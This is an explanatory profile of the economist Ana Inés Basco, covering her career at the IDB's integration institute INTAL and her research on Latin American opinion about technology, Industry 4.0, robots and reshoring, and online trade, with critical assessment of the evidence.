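# Ana Inés Basco: career and work on automation, AI and trade in Latin America

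## Education, posts and present role

Ana Inés Basco is an economist and political scientist who trained in Buenos Aires and has spent most of her career on regional integration in Latin America. This involves lowering barriers to trade, investment and the movement of people between neighbouring countries, and setting joint rules. She worked at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) for at least sixteen years, and at the end of 2021 she became director of its Institute for the Integration of Latin America and the Caribbean (INTAL). She has since left the bank and directs an organisation called Insight LAC. Most of her published work concerns what Latin Americans think of new technology, how automation affects factories and trade, and how women fare in both.

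### The bank and its integration institute

The IDB, founded in 1959, is a development lender owned by its member governments. It has 48 members, 26 of which can borrow from it, according to *Conectando América Latina y el Caribe* (2025), the fiftieth issue of the bank's journal on integration and trade. The bank also provides governments with advice and research, which is INTAL's role.

The bank opened INTAL in Buenos Aires in 1965, when high customs barriers separated the region's economies and the two existing trade schemes, the Latin American Free Trade Association and the Central American Common Market, had little force. In his inauguration speech, part of which the IDB still publishes, the bank's first president, Felipe Herrera, gave the institute two tasks: to study the obstacles to integration objectively and to give the people working for integration a place to meet. He described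 this as academic work "at the service of a cause". INTAL's studies therefore come from an institute that exists to promote the integration it researches.

INTAL publishes on integration, foreign investment and trade in services, and builds databases and online platforms. It also trains officials and businesspeople, brings governments together for talks, and advises on and helps fund region-wide integration policies. Its regular publications include a report on Mercosur (the trade bloc centred on Argentina and Brazil) and Connexa, a bulletin on the region's trade negotiations. It has also worked with Latinobarómetro, a long-running opinion survey in 18 Latin American countries, to ask people about integration and technology.

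All this comes from a small office. An undated IDB staff list from Basco's time as director shows nineteen people, including her, of whom thirteen were consultants. That helps explain why so much of the institute's work, and of hers, is done jointly.

Regional integration has not advanced very far. In 2023, only 14.6% of Latin America and the Caribbean's goods trade took place inside the region, compared with 60% for the European Union, 50% for the United States, Mexico and Canada, and 21% for the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia, according to the IDB journal. Countries in the region mostly sell each other finished goods and rarely build products together. Goods that one country makes for another to finish account for about 10% of trade between them, compared with more than 30% in the Asian manufacturing network.

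### Training and first posts

Basco earned degrees in economics and political science at the University of Buenos Aires. She then completed a master's in regional economic integration at the International University of Andalucía, in Spain, and a postgraduate degree in international business management at Georgetown University, in Washington. IDB's *Ana Inés Basco*, the author biography on the bank's trade blog, gives these details and the fullest account of her early jobs. Before joining the bank, she was a consultant to Argentina's agriculture and transport ministries and worked in civil society organisations. At the bank, she was first a consultant in the division on the institutional capacity of the state, then a specialist in regional integration at INTAL, a post she held in July 2018.

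None of the earlier posts has a published date, but the length of her career at the bank gives an approximate start. Her biography credits her with 16 years there, as did Lucas Chiodi when he introduced an undated interview with her for the European University Institute, *Where do we go next in Latin America and the Caribbean?* The interview appears to date from December 2022, because Basco spoke of Spain's 2023 presidency of the EU as coming the following year and of the EU's negotiations with Chile, which ended that month, as just finished. That puts her start in 2006, but the 16 years may well include her time as a consultant, so 2006 is best read as the year she began working for the bank in any capacity.

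### Gustavo Beliz and her other co-authors

Gustavo Beliz, with whom Basco wrote some of her best-known work, was INTAL's director during her years as a specialist. A lawyer by training, he was Argentina's interior minister under President Carlos Menem from December 1992 to August 1993 and left over Menem's plan to reform the constitution. He founded a party, New Leadership, won 13% of the vote for head of the Buenos Aires city government in 1996, and sat in the city legislature from 1997. He was justice minister under President Néstor Kirchner from May 2003 to July 2004 and lost the post after a confrontation with Jaime Stiuso, a senior intelligence officer. He then moved to the IDB, where he worked on crime and public security until he took over INTAL in December 2014.

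Beliz got the institute interested in robots and algorithms. Its journal devoted an issue to robots and the future of work in 2017 and another to artificial intelligence in 2018. The IDB dates the end of his term to February 2019, but other accounts of his career date it to October. He returned to government in December 2019 as President Alberto Fernández's secretary of strategic affairs and stayed until mid-2022.

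Her other regular collaborators were mostly colleagues. She wrote with Paula Garnero on Industry 4.0, meaning factories whose machines, products and suppliers exchange data and partly run themselves. She wrote about women in companies with Magdalena Barafani, a consultant at INTAL. She and Nicolás Cañete reported on public attitudes to innovation, as in Cañete and Basco (2018), *¿Es la innovación un tema relevante para el desarrollo?* Her posts on the bank's English-language trade blog roughly track her changing interests: automated factories in October 2018, online commerce in February 2020, women in trade in February and October 2021, and opinion on regional integration in March 2022.

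According to her IDB biography, she "coordinated the publication" of a large number of studies on trade, Industry 4.0 and gender gaps. Coordinating a study can mean anything from designing it to overseeing its publication, so these studies are weaker evidence of her own views than texts she signed.

### Directing INTAL

Basco became director at the end of 2021, according to the IDB's list of INTAL's heads, which gives no exact date. She succeeded Pablo García, who had taken office in 2020. On Think Tanks, a directory of policy research institutes, is consistent with this. It lists García as leader in 2021 and Basco in 2023, with no entry for 2022.

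A year into the job, she told Chiodi that INTAL had four areas of work:

- regional integration itself;
- exports of higher value than raw commodities;
- trade and gender;
- trade and the environment, which she tied closely to energy and food security.

INTAL had counted fourteen integration and trade initiatives in the region, including the Pacific Alliance, the Andean Community and the Caribbean's CARICOM, and Basco saw "regulatory disarray" among them. She did not think the region could aim for anything like the European Union at this stage. She wanted the existing bodies to bring their rules closer together, and she suggested smaller goals that governments could reach, such as recognising one another's university degrees.

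The IDB journal's introduction attributes the low level of regional trade to non-tariff barriers, weak customs systems, poor roads and digital networks, and weak links between companies. Closer rules among the fourteen bodies could help with the first two. They would not provide new roads, and the region's spending on infrastructure fell from about 4% of GDP in the early 1980s to 1.4% in 2021. Basco's diagnosis seems right but incomplete, because it covers only the part of the problem that costs less to fix.

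The second and fourth areas conflict somewhat. Basco wanted Latin America to depend less on commodities, but she also saw the war in Ukraine as an opportunity for the region to supply the world with energy. She pointed to its capacity to make green hydrogen and to its lithium, which is itself a commodity. To reconcile the two aims, she proposed that countries sell more knowledge-based services, both on their own and as inputs to other products, and look to the EU for finance and cooperation on energy. On the environment, she argued that because much of the region's output is agricultural, a changing climate lowers its harvests, and new environmental standards abroad can then shut out what it does produce.

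The gender work started from women's low share of export jobs and of exporting businesses. Technology was not one of the four headings, although she had written a lot about it. It was covered through INTAL's yearly survey of the skills companies were looking for.

Integra, an online platform on trade and integration, is a project from Basco's time as director. She presented it to Chiodi as a single home for all the region's initiatives. In the August 2024 issue of the IDB bulletin *Connexa*, INTAL's staff used Integra to estimate the growth of the region's services exports and to calculate that the region's goods travel an average of 6,831 kilometres to reach their buyers.

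Through Integrados, a programme for young people, INTAL and ESglobal brought young Europeans and Latin Americans together to discuss trade and the environment, and planned to publish their views. Basco based her case for the programme on the opinion surveys, in which around 70% of Latin Americans supported regional integration and the young supported it most. She concluded that the institute should train young leaders in the subject. In the interview she gave no figures for how many people took part or what they went on to do.

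### Leaving the bank, and Insight LAC

Two biographies of Basco list different current jobs. The one on the IDB's blog lists her as director of INTAL, as does the bank's undated staff list. The newer one, on her author page at the customs and trade news site Aduana News, lists her as director of Insight LAC and describes her leadership of INTAL in the past tense.

The newer biography is almost certainly right. The IDB text still credits her with 16 years at the bank, so it probably dates from around 2022 and seems not to have been revised since. The newer biography also accompanies *Blockchain vs. Bureaucracy*, an article on foreign trade that she wrote with the lawyer Lautaro Ramirez, published by Aduana News. The site's index dates the article to 28 May 2025, which makes the accompanying biography the earliest dated sign that she had left the bank.

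In 2024 the IDB and an institute of the University of Buenos Aires invited research proposals on integration and infrastructure, and Basco was one of five jurors who chose six of the 197 proposals. The IDB journal published the resulting studies in October 2025 with an affiliation for each of the other four jurors, three of them bank staff, but none for her. This also suggests that she had left the staff by the time the issue went to press. It does not show whether she was still there when the jury met, since one of the other jurors was an outsider.

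So she left INTAL between 2023, when On Think Tanks still listed her as its leader, and May 2025. Neither biography gives a date or reason for her departure. INTAL kept publishing under its own name through at least August 2024.

Basco's biography doesn't explain what Insight LAC does, who funds it or when it began. "LAC" is the usual abbreviation for Latin America and the Caribbean. Ramirez, an associate there, also runs his own trade consultancy and has advised several international organisations on integration, so Insight LAC could be a consultancy or a small policy group. Basco also teaches university courses on economic, human and social development, but the biography leaves out where.

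The article with Ramirez at least shows what she has argued since. Basco and Ramirez want Latin American customs offices, health agencies, banks and exporters to share one blockchain, a record that many parties hold in common and none can alter unnoticed. A certificate of origin or an import permit would go into it once, and everyone could check it there. Smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically once agreed conditions are met, could then release cargo or make payments. Basco and Ramirez concede that national laws would first have to give such electronic documents the same force as paper ones, and that officials would need training. In their view, the technology is ready and the main obstacle is that agencies and countries do not work together.

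Basco and Ramirez put no number on the savings. A study from the 2024 competition offers a rough comparison, though for a different reform. Alvaro Lalanne, of the University of Montevideo, estimated the effect of having two countries' border officials carry out their checks together, as they now do for only a third of Mercosur's overland trade. At the crossing between Fray Bentos in Uruguay and Gualeguaychú in Argentina, joint customs control would take about two hours off a wait of nearly nine and cut freight costs between the two countries by up to 3.1%. Across the bloc's other crossings, the IDB journal puts the gain at between 5.3 and 25 million dollars a year, a small sum for economies of that size. The result supports Basco and Ramirez's point that institutions are the obstacle, since the time is saved by getting two customs services to cooperate, without blockchain. It also makes their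 talk of radically transforming the region's trade look optimistic.

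## Surveys of Latin American opinion on technology, 2017 to 2022

Basco's early writing on technology was mostly about public opinion. Between 2017 and 2022 she wrote or presented three opinion studies for INTAL, and in 2018 she used two of them to argue that Argentina was better placed than its neighbours for Industry 4.0.

### Young Argentines and robots

*Compás Millennial* was a study of Argentines aged 18 to 34. Basco introduced it on the bank's trade blog on 9 August 2017, asking whether they were ready for the "4.0 revolution". She called it "our study", but it is unclear how much of the work she did.

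The questions covered how young people saw other parts of the world, which regions Argentina should seek closer economic ties with, how far the government should control immigration and imports, and how robots would affect work. According to Garcinuño's *Más del 60% de los milenials argentinos apuesta por la integración comercial*, 64% favoured economic integration with Latin America, compared with 49% for Europe, 39% for China and 37% for the United States.

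Young people were more cautious when jobs were involved. Four in ten would let foreigners work in Argentina only if jobs were available, another 32% wanted strict limits on numbers, and 21% would admit everyone who wanted to come. On imports, 40% wanted the government to protect local production and employment, while 30% preferred a more liberal policy. Garcinuño does not report the number of respondents, so the finer breakdowns are hard to judge, such as the 89% support for regional integration on the centre-left and 59% on the left.

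Basco went on to cite the finding that seven in ten respondents expected robots to do much of the work people did in 2017 by 2027. Pacheco Pazmiño (2026), in *IA avanza en América Latina*, reported in October that the World Bank puts adoption of generative AI in the region at 17%, so the forecast looks early for Latin America. It is also hard to score because "much of the work" is vague, and respondents in 2017 were probably picturing machines in factories, not programs that write text and code.

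### A survey of 18 countries

For the region as a whole, INTAL relied on Latinobarómetro, which had by then been running surveys for more than twenty years. INTAL combined the answers with national statistics and released both as open data. Paula Alzualde of INTAL called the combination a powerful tool for designing development strategies.

*Techno-integration of Latin America* (Basco, 2017) used 20,200 of these interviews, from 18 countries. Basco wrote the study alone, so it is among the best evidence of her own views. The questions covered integration, democracy, equality, the environment, technology and innovation. For example, interviewers asked whether people were curious to try artificial meat, have a robot operate on them or ride in a vehicle driven by a robot, and most were not.

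Basco first looked at the answers on their own, then compared them with other answers from the same survey, and finally with outside statistics such as income per head and science spending. Her summary on the IDB's blog, *Instituciones, comercio exponencial y equidad en la era de los algoritmos*, reports that about 77% of respondents favoured regional economic integration and 62% favoured political integration. Four in five saw globalisation as an opportunity for growth, and 88% thought the internet and new technologies were important for getting by in the world. But 76% thought new technologies put jobs at risk, and only 14% had bought or sold anything online in the past month.

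Basco argued from these answers that Latin Americans want many of the same things: a more equal society, free movement of people, universal internet access, better democratic institutions and more say in government. She called this "a common agenda that must be addressed" and thought it could set the pace of regional integration, though she accepted that differences between the countries in size, income, exports and trade bloc membership make integration hard.

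The survey is good evidence that many people share these wishes, but weaker evidence that they want the region's countries to act on them together. A national government can extend internet access or reform its courts on its own. Free movement needs other countries' agreement, and nearly nine in ten respondents supported it for workers within the region. But economic integration ranked fairly low, with only one in four considering it important for development. Social policy, inclusion and poverty came first among eleven topics, with 49% of answers. Respondents' preferred partners for integration were the United States, followed by the European Union, China and Latin America.

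Demand for equality also varied between countries. Basco found that concern about equality and inclusion was highest in the richer countries, which had less poverty, and she suggested that poverty may keep a society from seeing it as a problem. This complicates a common agenda, because demand for the policy was weakest in the countries that had the most to gain from it.

Support for free movement may also be weaker than it looks. *Compás Millennial* offered young Argentines a choice of conditions and limits, and most chose one. The two surveys covered different people, and the regional question was only about workers from Latin America, but the gap between nearly 90% and 21% suggests that the wording of the question affects the answers a lot.

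Basco also found that internet and social media users were more likely to prefer democracy to other forms of government and more willing to report corruption. She inferred that internet access "would be acting" as a key support for democracy. The correlation cannot establish this, because internet users in 2017 were probably younger, better educated and better off than non-users, and any of those differences could explain it.

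### Argentina, "relatively closer"

In July 2018 Basco took the Argentine answers from the survey and built a short chapter on them, "Matriz exponencial: Argentina relativamente más cerca" ("Exponential matrix: Argentina relatively closer"). It is her signed contribution to a joint book on manufacturing, Basco, Beliz and colleagues (2018), *Industria 4.0*. She compared Argentina with the regional average on four questions:

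| Share of respondents who... | Argentina | Region |
|---|---|---|
| expected AI and robotics to displace more jobs than they create | 76% | 71% |
| thought children and the elderly would still need people to care for them | 93% | 85% |
| thought knowing how to use the internet indispensable | 94% | 88% |
| had made an online transaction in the past month | 21% | 14% |

Her blog summary gives 72% for the region on the first question, a negligible difference. Among Argentines, 79% thought universal internet access could not wait, even where people still lacked basic infrastructure such as roads. Only Brazilians supported this idea as strongly.

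Basco added that Argentina was among the region's leaders in internet use, income per head, research spending, and patents and researchers per inhabitant. She concluded that the country had the opportunity to convert its production to Industry 4.0, and that its population was more open to the change than others in the region.

This is reasonable as a ranking within Latin America, but it doesn't show how far away Industry 4.0 is, because nearly every comparison in the chapter is with the region. Another contributor to the book, Sergio Drucaroff, then an official in Argentina's production ministry, compared Argentina with countries elsewhere. He wrote that Argentina exported 234 dollars' worth of medium- and high-technology goods per inhabitant, compared with 901 dollars for Australia and 3,020 for Spain, though few people would call either of those countries a leader in manufacturing.

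The bigger problem is inferring how companies will use technology from consumers' attitudes. Someone who considers the internet indispensable and shops online is a willing consumer of technology, but whether a factory installs connected machines depends on credit, skilled staff, suppliers and the owner's confidence that the investment will be profitable. In the same book, the economist Martín Rapetti called a stable economy with low and predictable inflation necessary for taking advantage of the new technologies, and Basco's list includes no measure of economic stability. Research spending and patents are more relevant, but they measure a country's capacity to invent, and most factories buy their technology from someone else. Figures on the technology that companies use would be a better test.

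Basco's own figures also give mixed support for her claim about openness. Argentines were more pessimistic than the region about AI and robotics, but slightly less worried that science and technology in general would endanger jobs. On that question, 72% of Argentines agreed, compared with the 76% she reported for the region.

### Why expected job loss is not job loss

The 76% figure is the share of respondents who believe that AI and robotics will remove more jobs than they add. It has little authority as a forecast, because hardly anyone is in a position to observe the net effect across a whole economy. A cashier can see a self-service till, but the jobs that cheaper goods or new industries might create are much harder to picture, and many don't exist yet. To measure job loss, researchers have to track employment in companies or occupations that adopt a technology and compare it with employment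 in those that don't.

*Industria 4.0* contains some evidence of that kind, which suggests the opposite. Fernando Peirano cited a national survey of more than 3,500 Argentine companies, published in 2015, in which the small and medium-sized firms most active in technology and innovation had also created the most jobs. He concluded that technological change had favoured employment. The survey concerned actual jobs, but his conclusion also goes too far, because growing firms can better afford new technology and may take business and workers from firms that shrink.

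Basco observed in the chapter that the fear of machines taking jobs did not correlate with respondents' employment status or with unemployment in their country. The answers therefore don't seem to come from personal experience of the labour market. This doesn't make the fear wrong, because future job losses need not show up in today's unemployment rate. Basco also pointed to similar levels of concern in the United States (72%) and Europe (74%), where labour markets are very different.

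Later research supports her on this. In *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, of IE University in Spain, analysed more than 48,000 answers from 16 countries in the 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023 Latinobarómetro surveys. Education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of fear of losing work to AI. This fear peaked sharply in 2018 and then stabilised, although AI improved greatly between 2018 and 2023. This suggests that the fear did not track what the technology could do.

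People can also expect fewer jobs and still welcome the technology, or expect to be fine themselves. In *Nuevas tecnologías y trabajo* (2018), a survey by the Argentine university UADE, 75% of Argentines thought new technology would destroy more jobs than it created, almost the same as Basco's figure. Yet half thought technological change would leave the world better off in twenty years, and only 28% expected changes for the worse. More recently, the firms Reyes Filadoro and Enter Comunicación surveyed 700 Argentines aged 18 to 35, nearly the same age group as *Compás Millennial*. Most did not think AI would leave them without a job, and 76% were confident of getting the job they wanted, according to El Cronista's *Los jóvenes y el trabajo*. The 2017 question was about work in general and this one was about their own work, so both results can be right.

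### The 2022 study and opinion since

Basco was INTAL's director by the time it published *The Voice of Latin America* in 2022. Latinobarómetro had conducted about 20,000 interviews for it in 2020 and 2021, again in 18 countries. In a March 2022 post on the IDB blog, Basco reported that 71% of Latin Americans supported regional integration, the same as in 2018. Support was higher among men (76%) than women (67%), and people aged 16 to 25 were the most supportive age group (75%). Support ranged from 60% in Guatemala to 89% in Uruguay, the Buenos Aires Times reported.

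Basco was struck that the pandemic had not lowered support for integration. Support had usually followed the economy. It rose from 63% to 78% in the mid-1990s as the trade blocs took shape, and fell by five points around the slowdown that began in 2014. She suggested that people might now see trade and integration as a way out of the crisis. The interviews may also have come too early to show a decline, since opinion had taken several years to shift after 2014. But support does not seem to have fallen later. INTAL and Latinobarómetro afterwards recorded 79% support, the highest since the series began, according to the IDB's *Eight out of 10 Latin Americans support regional integration, a record number*.

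The technology part of the 2022 study was mostly about everyday use. About 92% of respondents used social media, but only 23% bought or sold online. Basco asked whether the rest lacked knowledge, trust or basic digital skills, and called on governments to remove the barriers. The phone figures need some caution because 47% of respondents reported having a smartphone, yet 64% reported using mobile apps for things like messaging and taxis. Some respondents may have shared a phone or not thought of theirs as a smartphone.

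Newer surveys cover people who have had a chance to use AI. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 28 countries, and 54% of respondents said AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. Latin Americans were on average more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and to feel excited about products that use it, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Dos tercios de los trabajadores dicen que la IA les ahorra tiempo* (2026).

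The most recent results, from September 2026, show less optimism about work. The Pew Research Center surveyed 42,151 people in 37 countries, and in Mexico 51% of young people expected AI to mean fewer jobs, compared with 30% of older people (Nacinovich, 2026, *El contundente pronóstico de los jóvenes sobre el impacto*). Both figures are well below the 71% in Basco's chapter, but Pew asked a different question and Mexico is only one country, so they don't show that fear of job losses has declined. The age gap is perhaps more interesting for INTAL, which has counted on the young as the strongest supporters of integration, because in Mexico at least they are also the most worried about AI's effect on jobs.

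## Research on automated factories and trade, 2018 to 2020

*Industria 4.0*, a July 2018 book, examines what factories were doing with automation, which surveys of Argentines' expectations couldn't show. INTAL produced it with the Argentine Industrial Union (UIA), the manufacturers' association. The book contains Basco's chapter on Argentine opinion, and she wrote the main text with Beliz, Garnero and Diego Coatz, the UIA's chief economist and executive director. The four signed the main text jointly, so it is not possible to tell which passages are hers.

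### What the book is based on

The main text reviews published research, consultants' surveys and figures from the International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade body. Eight short essays follow, by specialists who had spoken at a UIA conference in November 2017. The rest of the book consists of case studies of two Argentine companies, the car industry, and government policy in Germany and Mexico. The authors did not survey companies themselves, so the book's reliability depends on the studies they collected.

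The UIA also had an interest in the conclusions, because its members would benefit from all the policies that Basco and colleagues favour. Basco and colleagues recommend more credit for small manufacturers and praise two existing measures, a programme that develops suppliers for the state and a law favouring Argentine goods in public purchasing. These policies may still be sensible.

The authors count ten technologies behind Industry 4.0, including robots, internet-connected sensors, 3D printing, cloud computing and AI. Most already existed in some form, and the authors say the change comes from connecting them. For example, a conventional factory services a motor after a fixed number of hours. With sensors on the motor and software that looks for signs of trouble, the factory can wait until a fault is likely. The motor's manufacturer can read the same data remotely and sell the monitoring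 as a service.

To describe AI in industry, the authors drew on *Algoritmolandia*, INTAL's 2018 journal issue on the subject. They cite the whole issue without naming an author, so it is unclear from the citation whether Basco contributed to it.

### Tenaris and its customers

The fullest example of companies sharing data is Tenaris, a multinational that makes steel pipe for oil and gas wells and is part of the Argentine group Techint. Drillers can't know exactly how much pipe a well will need because conditions underground vary. Stopping work for lack of pipe is expensive, so oil companies tend to stockpile it. In the United States, they traditionally bought from distributors who held about six months' supply.

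Tenaris and the Argentine oil company YPF found a way to keep less pipe in stock. YPF shares its drilling plans with Tenaris, and the two companies use them to forecast the pipe each project will need. They update the forecast every week, and Tenaris schedules production to match. When a well needs pipe, YPF requests it through a shared digital platform. Tenaris confirms that it has the stock, ships the pipe and sends a digital delivery note that speeds up invoicing.

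In 2018 the companies were also testing a code on each pipe, which YPF could scan on arrival and use to record the order the pipes went down the well. Tenaris would then take back the unused pipes, and YPF would pay only for those it had used.

The reason this saves money is clear, but Basco and colleagues say only that the savings are significant and give no figure. The case is also weaker evidence about new technology than it seems, because Tenaris had taken over YPF's pipe supply about twenty years earlier, and their close relationship predated most of the software. A small supplier with a new customer could buy similar software and still not get the customer's drilling plans. Tenaris is also not a typical Argentine manufacturer, since it has 19,000 employees and more than 200 robots on its production lines.

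### Robots and plans to adopt them

China, South Korea, Japan, the United States and Germany held 75% of the world's industrial robots, according to the robotics federation's figures for 2016. These countries also made most of the world's supply. Argentina had 18 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 10 in Brazil, 30 in Mexico and 631 in South Korea.

The book's summary of findings misstates the world average. It gives 74 robots per 10,000 *inhabitants* in 2016, up from 66 in 2010. Basco and Garnero (2018) repeated both figures in *Industry 4.0*, an English summary on the IDB's blog. But the chapter on robots, which cites the federation, gives 74 per 10,000 manufacturing *workers*, up from 66 in 2015. The chapter must be right, because 74 per 10,000 inhabitants would mean about 55 million industrial robots worldwide, and the authors themselves put the total at about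 1.3 million. The wrong starting year also makes growth of 12% in a single year look like growth of about 2% a year.

The authors relied on a Boston Consulting Group survey for data on companies' plans. In Argentina, 34% of companies planned to adopt all the Industry 4.0 technologies within five years, compared with more than 70% in Germany and France. The most common obstacle was a lack of trained staff, which 70% of respondents named, while 65% were unsure that the investment would pay off and 64% mentioned resistance to change.

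These figures come from interviews in October 2017 with 78 executives at 66 Argentine companies. Of these companies, 41% had more than 1,000 employees and only 13% had fewer than 100. Most Argentine manufacturers are much smaller, so the true share with such plans was probably well below 34%. Planning to adopt *all* the technologies is also an odd test, since a food company may have no use for 3D printing.

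### Does automation bring factories home?

The book's main argument about trade has four steps:

1. Robots take over more of the work, so cheap labour becomes less of an advantage.
2. Companies deciding where to produce then give more weight to infrastructure, logistics, digital connections, energy costs and skilled people.
3. Some companies move production back to their home country or region, which is known as reshoring. Others spread it over smaller plants near their customers, which cheaper 3D printers and computer-controlled machine tools make more practical.
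4. Emerging economies can no longer count on low wages, so they have to compete on knowledge and technology. INTAL calls this building "innovative advantages".

Basco and colleagues call the effects on trade "still uncertain". They point out that cloud computing and connected sensors also make it cheaper to run factories far apart, which favours leaving production where it is. In their view, the outcome depends on why companies invest. A company that automates to produce more may import more parts, while one that automates to replace imported parts will import fewer.

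Their examples of reshoring are weaker than they first appear. Adidas was building robot-run shoe factories in Germany and the United States, which together would make at least a million pairs a year. That would have been a tiny share of its production. The company had made 300 million pairs in 2015, planned to add 30 million a year, and did not intend to drop its Asian suppliers. In late 2019 it announced that it would close both factories and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia.

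The authors attribute Burberry's decision to bring coat production back to England to slower demand in Asia and luxury customers' liking for British-made goods, with robots playing little part. In their contrasting case from Bangladesh, a sweater factory replaced 500 workers with 173 German knitting machines, but production stayed in the country. Bangladesh's textile exports grew by 19.5% between 2013 and 2016.

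The broader data also suggest that reshoring was rare. The authors cite an OECD paper by De Backer and colleagues (2016), which found that about 4% of the European companies surveyed had recently brought production home, and that companies made more than three moves abroad for every move back. They also cite an article in INTAL's journal by Pacini and Sartorio (2017), who looked for reshoring in the car industry, the largest user of robots. Pacini and Sartorio modelled trade between Germany, China, the United States and their main partners from 2006 to 2015 to see whether buying robots led a country to import fewer car parts. They found that it didn't, because robots raised output, and more output required more parts from abroad.

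Later research partly supports this. The World Bank paper *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (2018), by Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, found that when industries in rich countries used more robots, they imported more from developing countries, and their exports to those countries rose even more. But Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), which covered local labour markets between 1990 and 2015, found that robots in the United States had reduced employment in Mexico. An average across many countries can hide a loss in one, and Mexico is a likely case because many of its factories do assembly work for American customers.

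The book's warning to "emerging countries" is too general, because Mexico and Argentina face different risks. Mexico sells labour that American robots can replace. Argentina's exports depend much more on farming and other natural resources, so it has fewer factory jobs to lose to reshoring. Its greater risk is that new factories never come. Basco and colleagues touch on this when they discuss China, which was making more of its own parts and automating its simpler exports. They warned that if this continued, the factory work that poorer countries hoped to take over might never leave China.

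The blog post left out most of these doubts. Basco and Garnero kept the word "uncertain", but they also wrote that automation was eroding developing countries' traditional advantages, and they mentioned neither the European data nor the car industry study. Someone who read only the English version would think reshoring more likely than the book's evidence suggests.

### Innovative advantages and Beliz's foreword

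Beliz defined innovative advantages in a foreword that he signed alone. He distinguished comparative advantages, based on natural resources, from competitive advantages, based on lower costs. He wrote that innovative advantages come from applying knowledge and technology to production and can multiply the other two. The joint text differs slightly in describing the new technologies as displacing competitiveness based on wages and natural advantages.

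Beliz's version fits Argentina better. The book's conclusions treat natural resources as one of three pillars of the Argentine economy, alongside industry and science. Its examples of young technology companies include firms that use drones and satellite images to monitor crops. Those firms have customers because Argentina has so much farmland.

Other ideas in the foreword are also Beliz's own. He called AI a new factor of production, a basic input like labour or capital, because it creates virtual work done partly by people and partly by machines. The text he signed with Basco lists AI only as one of the ten technologies. He also wanted a "new technological social contract" between the state, companies, workers and scientists. His examples were government purchasing that favours new technology and wage agreements with clauses on innovation. He wrote that offshoring "gives way" to reshoring,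 which is much more confident than the joint text.

Coatz's essay indicates how far Argentina was from having innovative advantages. The country spent 0.6% of GDP on research and development, while China had increased its spending from 0.5% to 2% of GDP in twenty years. Of about 600,000 Argentine companies, 60 accounted for 80% of private research spending. Bank credit to the private sector was 13.4% of GDP, compared with 111% in Chile.

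Trade agreements might help a little. Basco and colleagues cite a study by Chelala and Martínez-Zarzoso (2017), in which countries that signed agreements with technology-transfer clauses increased their technology exports by 29%. Chelala and Martínez-Zarzoso also warned that an agreement can cancel this benefit if it pushes a country further into raw materials.

### *Travesía 4.0*: asking the factories

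The 2018 book lacked good data on what technology Argentine companies used. *Travesía 4.0* (Albrieu, Basco and colleagues, 2019) supplied some. Its seven authors included Basco as well as Rapetti and Peirano, who had both written essays for the 2018 book. They surveyed 307 companies in six industries: processed food, steel and metalworking, vehicles and parts, textiles, farm machinery, and biopharmaceuticals. They modeled the survey on a Brazilian one so that they could compare the two countries.

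Fewer than 10% of the companies used the latest generation of technology in any part of their business. Nearly half expected to use much more of it within ten years, but six in ten said they were doing nothing to bring this about. The results for Brazil were similar. These findings support the view that the Boston Consulting Group's figure was too high, and show that companies' stated expectations are unreliable.

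The authors sorted the companies into three groups and named them after things found on mountains:

| Group | Share of companies | Technology | Share that export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condors | 6% | advanced, and most are investing in more | 61% |
| Alpinists | 45% | intermediate, and working to catch up | 45% |
| Trekkers | about half | first or second generation, with no steps to improve | 23% |

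The main obstacle was a lack of finance, whereas in the consultants' survey of mostly large companies it had been a lack of trained staff. Obstacles varied with how advanced a company was. Condors complained most about poor digital infrastructure and regulation, which they could not fix themselves. For Trekkers, their own culture and ignorance of the technology mattered more. Albrieu and colleagues therefore proposed different policies for each group: cheaper capital and better communications for the Condors, incentives to invest for the Alpinists, and help with management and business models for the Trekkers before they bought new machines. These proposals follow from the data and are more useful than the general advice in the 2018 book.

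The survey also included questions about jobs, an issue the earlier book had left open. In that book, Basco and colleagues cited two well-known estimates for the United States. Frey and Osborne (2013) put 47% of employment at risk of automation within about twenty years. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) put the share at 9%, because they looked at the separate tasks within each job, and few jobs consist entirely of tasks that a machine can do. Basco and colleagues leaned towards the second approach and expected many workers to move to other tasks, but wrote that they could not yet say how many jobs would be lost.

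*Travesía 4.0* reports that 22% of companies had added staff because of automation in the previous five years and 19% had cut staff. Among the Condors, 62% had added staff and 6% had cut staff, but this group included only about 18 of the 307 companies, so roughly eleven had hired and one had cut. The companies reported these figures themselves and may prefer not to blame automation for dismissals. The figures also count companies, not workers, so one large factory that closes a production line can cut more jobs than several small ones add by each hiring a technician.

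Younger companies, exporters and those that sell mainly to other businesses were more likely to have automated and added jobs, while company size made no clear difference. The companies were more pessimistic about future jobs, especially in repetitive work such as managing stock and maintaining equipment. When hiring, they cared most about soft skills like teamwork and communication, which 93% called very or somewhat important.

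### A platform for the G20, and online trade

Basco also worked on a proposal for the G20 with Beliz and Belisario de Azevedo, an INTAL colleague who had helped with both studies. It came out as a discussion paper in 2018, the year Argentina chaired the G20, and then in a journal of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy. In *Harnessing the opportunities of inclusive technologies in a global economy*, Beliz, Basco and de Azevedo (2019) asked G20 governments to support a digital platform called "Accelerating the Jobs of the Future". The T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20, would use it to produce research, inform policy and bring together possible partners. The Global Solutions Initiative published a shorter version as a proposal from INTAL and the IDB rather than as the three authors' personal view.

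A shared platform could help a government find out what has worked elsewhere, but most of the obstacles in *Travesía 4.0* did not come from a lack of that information. A small manufacturer that can't get a loan gains little from a network of think tanks. The companies most likely to benefit were the Trekkers that didn't know the technology, but they are also the least likely to look for it on an international website.

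The 2018 book had already discussed online trade, the subject of Basco's February 2020 blog post. Basco and colleagues saw it as a way for small companies to reach foreign customers without intermediaries. They cited a study of 61 countries by Lendle and Olarreaga (2017), which found that distance reduced trade on eBay about 65% less than it reduced international trade as a whole. They also listed obstacles for Latin American buyers, such as not having a credit card and doubting that the payment is safe or that the goods will arrive.

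The eBay result is encouraging for companies that make shoes or clothes, which fit in a parcel. It is little evidence about sales of car parts or farm machinery, where the buyer needs credit, technical support and often a long relationship with the supplier, as YPF had with Tenaris. In his foreword, Beliz noted further barriers, including strict private quality standards and unequal access to credit, which selling online does not remove.

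## Skills for automated economies and women in trade, from 2020

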